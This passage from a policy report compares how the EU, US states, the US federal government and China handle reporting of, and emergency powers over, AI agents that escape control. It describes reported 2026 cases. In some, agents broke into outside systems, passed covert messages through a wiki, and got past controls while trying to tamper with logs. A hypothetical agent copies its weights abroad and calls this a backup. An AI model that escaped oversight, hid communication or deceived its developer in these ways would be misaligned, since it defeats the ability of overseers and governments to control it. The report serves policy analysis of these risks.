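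In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another break-in, involving a German wiki, to European officials, but would not say when the report had arrived, according to a later Fortune article (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

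### How far the cases can guide emergency planning

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how companies would behave in one. With lives at risk, OpenAI might have phoned the Australian government within the hour. It might also have said less, because the legal risk would have been much greater. The delays of 2026 are better evidence of existing routines, which an organisation falls back on when it does not yet know how serious an incident is.

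The cases also provide little evidence about response across borders. OpenAI controlled the models its agents ran on and could stop the agents without asking a foreign government to act. The hardest parts of responding to an escaped model, such as shutting it down in several countries at once, remain untested.

There may be other break-ins that no one has found or disclosed. The known ones come from companies that searched their records and published at least some of the results, so the true delays could be longer. The one well-documented warning to a foreign government went to Australia, a close ally of the United States, where OpenAI had to expect at worst a public rebuke and an inquiry. A company that found its agent inside a Chinese ministry's network would have to consider whether Beijing would take the incident for an American attack, and whether Washington would want the company to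 warn Beijing at all.

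## Incident reporting and emergency powers in the European Union

OpenAI had no clear deadline for warning Australia about the Medicare portal. The European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents since August 2025, when the relevant part of the AI Act took effect. The duty depends on where a company offers its model, so an American developer that sells in Europe must report to the European authorities even if the US government does not require a report.

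The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures.

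### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

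The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. For example, a power cut that engineers repair within two days is serious but hardly irreversible. Every item on the list is also a harm that has already happened, so the definition might not cover an escaped model that is inactive. The Future Society's compulsory reports have the same gap.

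### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement has led to, and it runs from when the company becomes aware of that involvement.

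| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

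A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps so that authorities hear first about incidents that can still spread. A company must also report an incident when it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. This resembles the nuclear notification convention's rule on unproven causes.

The first report has the same contents in all four categories. The company gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. It also describes what it has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. It can add a root cause analysis later, along with any patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

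According to the chapter's introduction, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies should keep records beforehand because they may lose or overwrite the relevant information before they realise that anything serious has happened. The late discoveries of 2026 support this advice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must keep incident reports for at least five years.

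The Code is voluntary. A developer that has not signed it must still obey Article 55, but can show compliance in another way and has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list.

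### What the Commission can do after a report

The Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require the developer to provide access. It can then request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

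The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

Withdrawal from the European market is a strong threat to a company with millions of European customers, but it has two weaknesses as an emergency power. The Commission can address such a request only to the model's developer, who may have no control over a copy on someone else's servers, and not to the cloud company that could switch those servers off. And if the developer used the model only internally and never sold it, there is nothing to withdraw. The Act also sets no timetable in hours for these steps, so they are better suited to building a legal case than to stopping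 a running system.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets these authorities spot harmful patterns. The authorities must notify the Commission of the serious incidents reported to them.

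When the Commission consulted on this guidance in 2025, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect. Even if it already applied, it would be poorly suited to the break-ins of 2026, which involved general-purpose models during training or testing.

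### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light less than two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them on their incidents before making them public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly a day after linking its agents to the break-in, so its briefing, if it counted as a first report, came well within the Code's five-day limit. The European authorities therefore knew much more about these incidents than Australia's would about the Medicare portal.

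OpenAI's record on other incidents is less clear. Outside researchers discovered that its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to each other for two months in the spring, leaving about 18,000 posts there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the incident, although the Commission had publicly confirmed earlier that month that it had. The Commission's confirmation is the better evidence, but it gave no date for the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

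In another case, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report, though the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

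In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

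The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although Fischer and Presta and several news outlets referred to an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

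### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in fell under Article 55, partly because they disagree about harm. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. On that reading, it arguably was not a serious incident. A break-in that exposed personal data might breach fundamental rights rules, but most of the attacks reported in 2026 did not expose any.

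The Commission takes a wider view in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, which count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could reject this interpretation. OpenAI has signed the Code, which also covers such breaches, so it is awkward for the company to argue that it never had to file a report. But the Code only describes a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's definition of a serious incident.

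Fischer and Presta cite a Lawfare article in support of their doubts, although its position is more mixed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If that is right, OpenAI did what the law required in July, but the next company to lose control of a model in a test might not have to report it.

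The dispute is also about when the duty begins. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was its internal research model, which it never released.

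However, the European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI had reporting duties for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale in Europe. This argument seems sound for the Hugging Face incident, but it depends on which models a company happened to be testing, and it would have failed if the research model had acted alone.

Broader arguments also support including internal tests. Under the Code, signatories should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2(8) also does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The agents reached real systems, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so an accidental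 escape probably does not qualify.

On the wording alone, the critics have a strong case about unreleased models. The result is hard to defend, because companies run their most dangerous tests before release, when the safeguards may be switched off. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be fastest but would have the same weakness as the existing guidelines. If the Commission opens proceedings and OpenAI contests them, the EU's courts may settle the matter, though probably not for years.

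### Response plans and countries outside the EU

Reporting gives the AI Office information, but the AI Act has no plan for what governments should do with it once a developer loses control of a model. The Code leaves much of the response to companies. Its signatories must set risk levels in advance and decide which safeguards each level requires. If a risk is unacceptable or may soon become so, they must act, for example by restricting the model's use or taking it off the market. This is close to a tripwire, although each company chooses its own levels.

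The EU also has general crisis arrangements that could help. In June 2025 its member governments adopted a blueprint for managing large-scale cyber incidents, which sets out how national cyber agencies and EU bodies should work together. Officials could presumably use it if an escaped model attacked hospitals in several member states, but they might hesitate if the model was running where it should not be and had attacked nothing. The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which coordinates disaster help such as firefighters and field hospitals, has an emergency centre that operates around the clock and accepts requests from any country, though it is not known for tracking down software.

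Article 55 does not require the AI Office to warn a country outside the EU. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they already have confidentiality arrangements with them. The Commission wants its high-risk incident reports to match the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. This would make incidents easier to compare across countries, but it would not provide a way to send warnings within hours.

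In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter expected the AI Office to receive information that no other authority had. They urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets. The duty to report has since brought in such information, but there is still no duty to pass it on.

### The seven questions when one country is in the EU

Suppose country B, where a cloud provider is hosting copies of the escaped model, is in the EU, while A and C are not. The company in A sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code.

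Detection would still depend mainly on the company. Signatories must monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators free access to them. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to suspected risks. Even so, outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems cases. Küsters doubts that companies can rely on reading their models' written reasoning, because a warning sign appearing across millions of runs produces too many alarms to act on.

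The Code's threshold is useful in this case because the copying of a model's weights is a reportable breach even if no further harm has occurred. The company would have five days to tell the AI Office, so B could learn of the escape even if A's government kept silent. No treaty on AI currently provides for this. But five days is too long if the copies are spreading, and C would find out only if somebody chose to tell it.

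The report would describe the model and what the company had tried, and the company could use the report's recommendations to ask for particular accounts to be suspended. The company would not have to supply a digital fingerprint of the files or a list of the servers. The AI Office could press the company for these details, but an order to B's cloud provider would need a legal basis outside the AI Act. B could ask its EU partners for help under the general crisis arrangements. The AI Act would not entitle A or C to assistance, or entitle B to assistance from them.

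The EU does more to keep safety measures up to date than to provide assistance. Signatories review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss, and they send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. The AI Office needs staff to read these updates, and in 2025 the chairs of the drafting group recommended that its safety unit grow to 100 people. They also complained that no one there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They had assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

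## Incident reporting and emergency powers in the United States

The developers behind the 2026 break-ins are all American, but they had a clearer duty to report to the EU than to the US federal government. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an escape by an AI agent. States have partly filled this gap. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third to use the same template. All three laws deal mainly with transparency and reporting, and none lets an official shut down a model in an emergency.

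### What the state laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these events:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the altering or copying out of those weights, leads to death or bodily injury.
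- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

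Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, but the procedures differ.

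| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
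| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

When a reporting deadline starts running may matter as much as how long it is. Under California's wording, a company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigation is over. OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before it wrote to Australia. A company would find that argument harder to make in Illinois if it already had good reason to believe an incident had occurred.

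The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks, because it applies only if a critical safety incident poses the imminent risk, and a loss of control does not count as one until it has hurt someone. If a runaway model were about to disable a hospital's equipment, its developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened yet, unless the model had also deceived the developer. A court might well reject that argument, but a rule for the most urgent cases should clearly exclude it.

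Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a fine if they don't. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This makes part of a company's contingency plan legally binding, although the company writes the plan and could keep it vague. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, but its framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028.

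### Why the break-ins did not clearly qualify

None of the break-ins clearly met the states' definition, mainly because nobody died or was injured. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury. The category for catastrophic harm covers autonomous cyberattacks, which several of the incidents were, but they caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require any harm. It hardly fits the Gemini and Claude cases, in which the models did not need to deceive anyone to get online. It fits the Hugging Face case better, because OpenAI's agents got past its controls and tried to tamper with logs. The test they were taking measured their skill at cyberattacks, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially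 higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to beat a test.

The definition fits poorly with the reasons California's legislators gave for the law. In its opening findings, they name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk and describe timely reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. An agent that escapes without hurting anyone is good evidence of such a capability, but in most cases the law doesn't require a report unless someone is injured.

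SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review every year the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not the definition of an incident. New York has more flexibility because its new office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to require reports of near misses without a new law, though a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the Act's definition of an incident.

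### California's recommendations and its lawsuit

After the break-ins, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend ways of requiring outside evaluations of AI models and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He had vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement two years earlier. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom also asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the break-ins. Extending reporting in this way would address the main weakness of SB 53.

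The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

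The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. It was sensible to consult the emergency office because it already receives incident reports under SB 53.

None of these recommendations is law. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The legislature could still narrow the powers or reject them. Two related bills are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors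 with standards for their independence. These organisations and auditors could provide some of the inspectors the wider plan would need.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case could help settle who is responsible when an agent acts on its own. Fischer and Presta point out that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that the attacker intended to enter a computer without authorisation. That is hard to prove when no person chose the target. California's allegation may avoid this difficulty because it concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen.

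If the state won, developers would have a strong financial reason to isolate their tests properly. The result would also suit critics such as Tucker and colleagues, who see the incident as a corporate failure. But it would do little for emergency response, because the state filed its lawsuit four months after the break-in and a judgment could take years.

### What the federal government has in place

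The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Fischer and Presta list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI, and write that they committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits. (Reuters lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.)

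The companies' voluntary commitments now have deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to check against.

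Newsom argues that Trump is leaving companies to regulate themselves. This is a fair description of the Accord, though a voluntary agreement can take effect faster. The companies should have auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. The Accord would be weak in an emergency, because a company with an auditor still has no legal duty to tell the federal government that its model has escaped, and the auditor cannot order the company to stop the model.

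The federal government mostly prepares for AI incidents as a branch of cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024. In January 2025 it published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended adding AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents and to the standards for response teams. These documents would help officials respond to a hacked AI system, but they are not a contingency plan for loss of control, because they do not specify who would order the shutdown of an escaped model or how to find its copies.

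### The three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

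Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would not set binding federal safety standards. Its reporting rules are more ambitious. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, describes broader reporting that covers deception by models and incidents involving critical infrastructure, with civil penalties for near misses. These penalties could backfire, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to look too closely. A penalty for failing to report a near miss would be safer.

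Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This is a strong power, but by the time a developer seeks approval, the danger may already have passed or the model may have escaped. A rule that covers only releases would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased research model from breaking into Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an emergency power. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, and it remains a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", place its own evaluators inside AI companies, and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the alerts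 in June and July and asked why the test was continuing. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

### Could officials use a shutdown power?

The argument for a shutdown power is that a company may be slow to stop its own model, because doing so costs money and interrupts research, and employees may not want to admit that they have lost control. An official who cares only about public safety might not have let OpenAI's test continue after the alert of 27 June. The possibility of an outside order would also give managers a reason to act first.

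Bureau of AI objects that a legislature can create such a power in one sentence without settling the difficult parts. Officials need to know what evidence triggers an order, who can issue it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

The objection is right about the trigger, because "emergency" in California's recommendations and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI outline both depend on judgement. Two reasonable officials could read the same evidence differently. However, some judgement is unavoidable, since a purely numerical rule would probably miss the first unusual case. The 1986 nuclear notification convention has no fixed radiation level either. A bill could combine fixed triggers with judgement by listing a few events, such as a model's weights leaving the developer's control, that would always require an official to decide whether the danger justified a shutdown.

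Officials can act on a trigger only if someone reports the evidence for it, and under current state law OpenAI arguably had nothing to report in July. California's proposed shutdown power would therefore depend on its plan to widen reporting. If the legislature adopted the shutdown power without the reporting rules, officials would mostly learn of an emergency from the news.

Who would order a shutdown is just as unsettled. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that "state officials" could shut down systems they consider dangerous. The Office of Emergency Services would be an obvious candidate because it is used to acting at night and on weak information, but it would need people who understand AI models. If Congress also passed the SAFE AI Act, a federal official could oppose a shutdown California had ordered, for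 instance because a federal agency relied on the model. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A shutdown law with the same exception might not cover models that the armed forces use.

OpenAI's shutdown of its own research model gives some support to sceptics of the procedure, since the company did not notice for six days that a version was still running. Bureau of AI also warns that nobody may have worked out which other systems would fail when a widely used model stops. California requires companies to have "verified" protocols. This would meet much of the objection if verification means a live drill in front of an independent inspector, but not if an auditor only reads a written plan.

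These are good reasons to write the bills carefully, but not strong reasons to oppose the power itself. Without it, an official who believes a model is dangerous has to persuade the company or ask a judge for an order, and neither method is better tested. The bigger limitation, which the EU also faces, is that an order to the developer will not stop a copy on somebody else's servers. A bill would have to cover cloud providers too, and even then it would reach only those subject to American law.

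The power would also need limits. A first order could last a few days and then lapse unless a court extended it. This would give the state time to investigate, and a governor who disliked a particular company could not keep its products offline indefinitely.

### The state laws and the seven questions

Suppose country A is the United States, and the company is headquartered in California and also operates the model in New York and Illinois. It is early 2027, so all three laws apply. As before, the company notices the transfer on a Saturday and finds the servers in B on Sunday.

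The company would be responsible for detecting the escape. The states also accept reports from the public, which could help because outsiders found some of the 2026 cases. But the escape might not meet the threshold for reporting, since copying the weights is not reportable until it leads to injury or death. The agent's description of the transfer as a routine backup might be reportable as deception, because it happened during ordinary work rather than a test. But if a thief had used the agent's password, the company might have no duty to report until someone was hurt.

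If the company accepted that it had to report, New York and Illinois would receive the report by about Wednesday, and California might wait more than a week longer. B and C would not hear from the company. California and Illinois may forward reports to the federal government, their own legislatures and governors, and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include B, but the office would have no duty to send one.

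B would learn very little from a report anyway. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The reporting forms in all three states also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model, as this one did. The company does not have to list the rented servers or describe what it has tried so far, and updates are optional.

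The state laws provide no authority or assistance that would help to stop the copies. They do better on upkeep. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year, and California will publish anonymous summaries of incidents annually from 2027. In New York and Illinois, large developers must pay for the administration of the law and name three contacts for official inquiries, so an official in New York would at least know whom to call at the company. None of the laws requires the state and the developers to practise responding to an emergency together.

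### The federal level and the seven questions

In the same case, federal officials would depend on the company's voluntary efforts to detect the transfer. The internal safety teams promised under the Accord might notice it sooner, but the federal government has not set a general threshold for reporting AI incidents, a deadline for reports or a list of what they must contain. Federal officials might first hear of the escape from California or Illinois. They could then warn B and C through ordinary diplomatic contacts, or through the separate US-China channel if one of them were China.

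No federal agency has a power designed to stop an escaped AI model. A president could use older emergency laws, such as those that allow some control over communications networks in a war or national emergency. These laws would be a clumsy way to make one cloud provider suspend a few accounts, and the company could challenge the order in court. The SAFE AI Act would create a more suitable power over developers if Congress passed it.

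Federal cyber specialists could offer to work with their counterparts in B, but B would have no prior promise of help. Upkeep depends on the Accord's auditors and standards, and on whether CISA repeats its exercises. Its two exercises in 2024 took place before any of the break-ins, so they could not test how agencies would respond to a company that had lost track of its own model.

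## Incident reporting and emergency plans in China

China sets much shorter reporting deadlines than the EU or the American states. Some organisations must report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most others have four hours. But these rules cover computer networks in general, and China has no comprehensive AI law. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for faster AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). If a model escaped, officials would have to rely on a mixture of emergency law, cybersecurity rules and AI guidance, only some of which is binding.

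| Text | Does it bind, and whom? | Does it cover an AI system acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) and national emergency plan (2025) | Yes: officials at every level, and organisations where an emergency occurs | Not by name, but the definition of an emergency is wide enough |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Yes: anyone who runs a network or online service in China | Only if it harms networks, systems or data |
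| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but the passage on AI is general | It mentions AI risks, without a specific duty to report them |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes: providers of services to the public | No, they deal mainly with content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | No | Yes, it discusses loss of control |
| Emergency guide for generative AI services (2025) | No, it advises providers | Partly; its incident categories come from a general cybersecurity standard |
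| Opinions on AI agents (2026) | They direct policy and set few fixed duties for companies | Yes, they list "loss of operational control" as a risk |

### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a new national emergency plan. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats the plan as a sign that the authorities consider AI a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to natural disasters and epidemics.

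The plan's text supports a weaker reading. Its main contents, as published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mention AI safety once, in a list of things officials should monitor. That list includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, but also traffic conditions and the movement of people. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events, and does not mention AI there.

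An AI emergency could still come under the plan. The plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents, and its examples of each type are not exhaustive. Both the plan and the law behind it, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), define an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires an emergency response. An escaped model could meet this definition before it hurts anyone. Officials must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, whatever its current grade. The plan also calls for them to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous.

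However, the plan's details are a poor fit for software. Under the plan, energy agencies must keep the electricity on, whereas the harshest containment measures Gruetzemacher describes would turn it off. Specialised plans set the conditions for starting a national response, and the government has not published such a plan for AI.

### Reporting within hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued the incident reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to domestic and foreign organisations that run networks in China. According to the English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the deadline depends on the organisation:

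- An organisation whose incident affects critical information infrastructure has one hour to tell the responsible cybersecurity agency and the police.
- A body under the central government has two hours to tell its own cyberspace office.
- Any other operator has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority, which then has one hour to tell the CAC.

If the operator doesn't yet know the cause or likely course of an incident, its first report can give just the basic facts and the steps taken so far, and the operator must send the rest within 24 hours. It must report important developments immediately and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The CAC also runs a hotline, 12387, and encourages outsiders to report incidents. OpenAI had no comparable contact point when it tried to warn Australia.

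Under the measures, an operator faces heavier penalties if a late or false report causes significant harm, but may escape punishment if it took proper precautions, reported on time and limited the damage. This leniency partly addresses the concern raised at the Athens Roundtable that punishment discourages reporting.

China sorts cybersecurity incidents into four grades and requires reporting from the second lowest upward. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives one example of a reportable incident, a breach affecting the personal information of more than a million people. A December 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, put an incident in the top grade if it cut off water, power or transport for more than 10 million people, or caused direct losses above 100 million yuan. The final figures may differ. The draft also had a catch-all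 clause for other serious threats to national security or public order, which officials could apply to an escaped AI model.

The measures cover more than attacks. According to the regulator's explanation, printed in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, an incident can also result from human action or from a fault in hardware or software, so an agent that wiped a hospital's records by mistake would count. But the event must harm a network, a system or data, and a copy of a model sitting unused on a rented server may not have harmed any of these. The rules also work best when the organisation that suffers the damage reports it. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a company abroad, the victim would be outside the rules, and the developer could argue that its own network was unharmed.

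According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and its new language on AI covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. This gives regulators a legal basis for doing more, but the law still sets no deadline or threshold for reporting AI incidents.

### Loss of control in official guidance

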